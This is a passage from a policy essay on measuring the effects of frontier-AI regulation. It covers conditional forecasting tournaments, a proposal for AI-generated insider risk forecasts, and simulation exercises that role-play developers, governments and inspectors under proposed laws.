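In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the observations that would most change forecasters' minds about human extinction from AI. Their measure, value of information, combines how likely an event is with how much it would change a forecast. On a scale where the most informative question possible scores 100%, a question about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a poor response to them scored 6.34%, while one about limits on training compute scored 0.13%.

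Only eight forecasters gave these scores. Compute limits could still work despite a low score, since the forecasters may have thought governments were unlikely to adopt them. The low score does suggest that these forecasters would learn less from seeing a government pass a limit than from seeing how it handled a disaster.

### A better forecasting tournament

Asking forecasters for the risk with and without a law can give a badly misleading picture of the law's effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments adopt a capability limit if, and only if, there is a serious AI accident. In a world dangerous enough to have such an accident, the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the limit and 10% with it. In a safer world with no accident, the risk is 4%. Forecasters would correctly say that the risk is 10% if governments adopt the limit and 4% if they don't, even though the limit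 halves the risk in the world where they adopt it.

This problem is realistic. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought the United States was three times as likely to limit training compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. A tournament could reduce the problem by describing the same accident, date and foreign rivals in every scenario and changing only the law. The four scenarios would have no new law, a capability limit, a structural restriction, and both together.

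Each question would have to be worded precisely. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released both models.

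Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, says each forecasting question should specify the condition, the harm and its severity, the deadline, the places covered and the role the model must play. He would have AI systems make the forecasts, with read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes. If the forecast risk rose too high, regulators would pause development until it fell. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, so he would also use human forecasters until the AI systems catch up.

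Inside information could improve the forecasts, but companies might hide some of it. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits based on estimated risk give companies a reason to understate the risk. Outside forecasters would reduce that problem only if auditors could check that the forecasters had complete information. Abaluck also accepts that a forecast of danger shows that some action is needed, but not which action would work.

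Organisers could never fully score a forecasting tournament on policies, because once a government adopts one law, forecasts about the alternatives can't be tested. They could instead give more weight to forecasters who do well on related short-term questions, such as how many serious incidents developers will report next year. Both superforecasters and subject experts should take part. Superforecasters predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did.

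### Simulation exercises

Some outcomes, including a seizure of power, are too dangerous to study in real life. In a simulation exercise, people would play the developers, governments and inspectors under one of the proposed laws. The organisers would assign the law at random and record whether developers skipped tests, whether anyone found a loophole, and whether officials gave up their emergency powers afterwards.

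A few exercises could reveal a gap in a law, such as nobody having the authority to inspect a contractor, but they couldn't measure the law's effect precisely. If players seized power in 50% of exercises under one law and 30% under another, the organisers would need about 93 exercises for each law to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. AI systems could play some of the parts to make this affordable, if a smaller set of exercises with people showed that the AI systems behaved like human players. Players also face no real consequences, so they may take chances that a chief executive or president would avoid.
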